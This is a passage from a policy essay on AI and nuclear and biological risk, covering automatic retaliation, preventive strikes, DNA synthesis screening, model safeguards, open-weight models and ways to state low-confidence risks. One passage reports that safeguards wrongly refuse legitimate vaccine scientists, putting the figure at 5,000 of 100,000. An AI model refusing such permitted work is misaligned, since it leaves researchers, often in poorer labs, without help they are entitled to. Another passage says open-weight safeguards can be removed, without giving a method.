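Automatic retaliation fails all three tests, though there is a serious argument for it. If AI let an enemy kill a country's leaders and cut its communications within minutes, a system that needed no order could still deter the attack. But if nobody ever develops that capability, the country has only added a risk of accidental war. That risk was about 1 per cent over 30 years in the earlier example of a system that fires when a daily message fails to arrive. If an accidental war would be as bad as the attack, the system is worthwhile only if it prevents an attack that had more than a 1 per cent chance of happening in that time. A country with submarines at sea already has most of the deterrent that automatic retaliation would provide.

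The owner of an AI system can switch it off but may be unable to convince a rival that it is off. In a crisis, the rival might attack the system before it can misread something.

A preventive attack on a rival's AI laboratories is an even worse precaution. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival's project will lead to a successful disarming strike, and a 5 per cent chance that bombing the project will lead to nuclear war. Even if the bombing ended the project for good, it would more than double the danger. But the project probably wouldn't end, because the surviving researchers could rebuild in secret, now with proof that their fears were justified. Threatening sabotage, the deterrence proposal discussed earlier, is less drastic, but carrying out the threat brings many of the same problems.

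### Materials, DNA and model safeguards

The most dependable precautions against misuse of weapons knowledge work regardless of how the attacker learned what to do. Guards around plutonium and highly enriched uranium stop even someone with a perfect bomb design. Limits on the ingredients of nerve agents and on who can obtain dangerous organisms work in much the same way, and all of these precautions would be worth having even without AI.

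DNA synthesis screening applies this idea to genetic material. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and many large suppliers voluntarily screen the orders. They compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that anyone ordering a risky sequence has a legitimate reason. The comparison takes little time, but a person has to look into the doubtful cases. AI tools that design new proteins may also produce dangerous sequences that don't resemble any of those the supplier checks against.

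The effectiveness of screening also depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose 90 per cent of suppliers screen and a malicious buyer tries them at random. If refusals have no consequences, the buyer can keep trying until a supplier fills the order. If each refusal has a 30 per cent chance of bringing an investigation that stops the buyer, his chance of success falls to about 27 per cent. With 98 per cent of suppliers screening, it falls to about 6 per cent. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can go straight to them, which is a strong argument for making screening compulsory everywhere.

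Developers add further protection by training models to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers over conversations and closing suspicious accounts. They can also limit the riskiest abilities to people whose identity and work they have checked. As described earlier, companies already apply some of these measures before they know whether a model has reached their thresholds.

Safeguards also block some legitimate scientists, because people who develop vaccines ask many of the same questions as people who want to misuse a virus. If 100,000 scientists need such help and the safeguards wrongly refuse 5 per cent of them, 5,000 lose it. Checking identities might restore access for 4,000. The remaining 1,000 would probably include many from small laboratories and poorer countries, who may have no well-known institution to vouch for them. Private companies would also decide who counts as a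 legitimate scientist. A fair system needs a quick appeal, an emergency route during an epidemic and restrictions narrow enough to avoid blocking ordinary biology.

### What if anyone can download the model?

The developer of an open-weight model has published the numbers that make it work, so people can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Generous and colleagues say that safeguards are "notoriously brittle" anyway, that open models are not far behind the best closed ones, and that the United States cannot control what other countries release. They admit they have found no satisfactory answer.

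Safeguards on closed models can't keep knowledge secret for long, but the delay is useful if governments act during it. If open models take a year to catch up, governments have a year to extend DNA screening and prepare treatments before the same help becomes available to everyone. Safeguards are also most likely to catch careless people, who use whatever model is convenient and leave a record with the company that runs it.

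The objection is a good reason to rely more on physical controls as open models improve, and to test an open model more thoroughly before release, since its developer can never recall it. If China and the United States exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, that might help with models from both countries.

Generous and colleagues also mention a network to produce and distribute countermeasures rapidly, in the spirit of civil defence. Faster vaccines and better detection of outbreaks easily pass the first test, because natural epidemics will happen whatever AI can do. They see the obstacle as political, since governments have rarely wanted to spend much on protection against threats that may never materialise.

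### Signs to watch

| What to watch | More worrying | Less worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarine patrols | A state suddenly pulls its boats into guarded waters, or sends more to sea, for no obvious reason | Patrols continue as usual, though this is weak evidence |
| Sensor networks | Thousands of drones or relay stations appear in the open ocean | New sensors stay near their owner's coast |
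| Research on detection | Independent teams detect a quiet submarine by a new method from tens of kilometres away | The signal disappears in repeated sea trials |
| Launch procedures | A state automates retaliation or lets more people order it | Auditors confirm that people have time to decide and can refuse |
| Help for weapon makers | A large trial with current models and trained people finds a clear gain | The same trial finds little difference, with a narrow margin of error |
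| DNA suppliers | They fill authorised test orders without asking questions | They refuse and report them |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations, so how far each one changes an estimate should depend on how much more likely it is under one explanation than another. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival can follow all of the country's submarines. If the rival then does something that is twice as likely if it has this ability as if it does not, the official should raise the estimate to about 10 per cent. That would justify a closer look but not a change in launch procedures.

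The size of an uplift trial matters for the same reason. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI doubles novices' success should lower that estimate to about 40 per cent if a trial as small as the 2025 one finds no significant difference. They should lower it to about 17 per cent if the same result comes from a trial large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling.

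An absence of published research is harder to interpret. Generous and colleagues warn that a state would hide any breakthrough that gave it a strategic advantage. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, and he guessed correctly that the work had become secret. A sudden gap in research on submarine detection might also mean that the work had become secret, or it might mean that the method didn't work and the money ran out.

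### How to state a risk with low confidence

An official who says that a disarming strike "cannot be ruled out" has told people almost nothing, because the phrase fits a chance of one in three and a chance of one in a million. "There is no evidence of a threat" is just as unhelpful if nobody could have collected the evidence. A better statement gives a rough probability and then says separately how much confidence the official has in it. With invented figures, it might read:

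> We think there is perhaps a 1 to 5 per cent chance that any rival will be able to follow all our missile submarines at once in the next ten years. We have low confidence in this estimate because we cannot see our rivals' secret work. We put the chance this low mainly because the signals a submarine gives off fade quickly in seawater. Repeated detections from tens of kilometres away would make us raise the estimate. Meanwhile, we are paying for quieter submarines, which we would want anyway.

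Low confidence here means that new evidence could change the figure a lot, not that the danger is small. A journalist may quote only one sentence, so it helps to state the probability and the confidence in the same sentence. A figure as precise as 3.7 per cent would wrongly imply that someone had measured the risk.

Officials should also say whom AI helps, and with what, when they describe the risks of weapons knowledge. "AI can help people make biological weapons" could describe a student who gets a better explanation of cell culture, which already happens, or a trained virologist who saves six months, which would be much more alarming.

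Secrecy makes this kind of candour harder for a navy. If it admits that its submarines may be vulnerable, it encourages a rival to keep looking for them, but if it says they are perfectly safe, its own legislature may refuse to pay for improvements. It can give legislators the details in private and publish a wider range. When the range changes, it should explain as much as it can about the evidence behind the change, or people will reasonably suspect that it changed the range for budget reasons.
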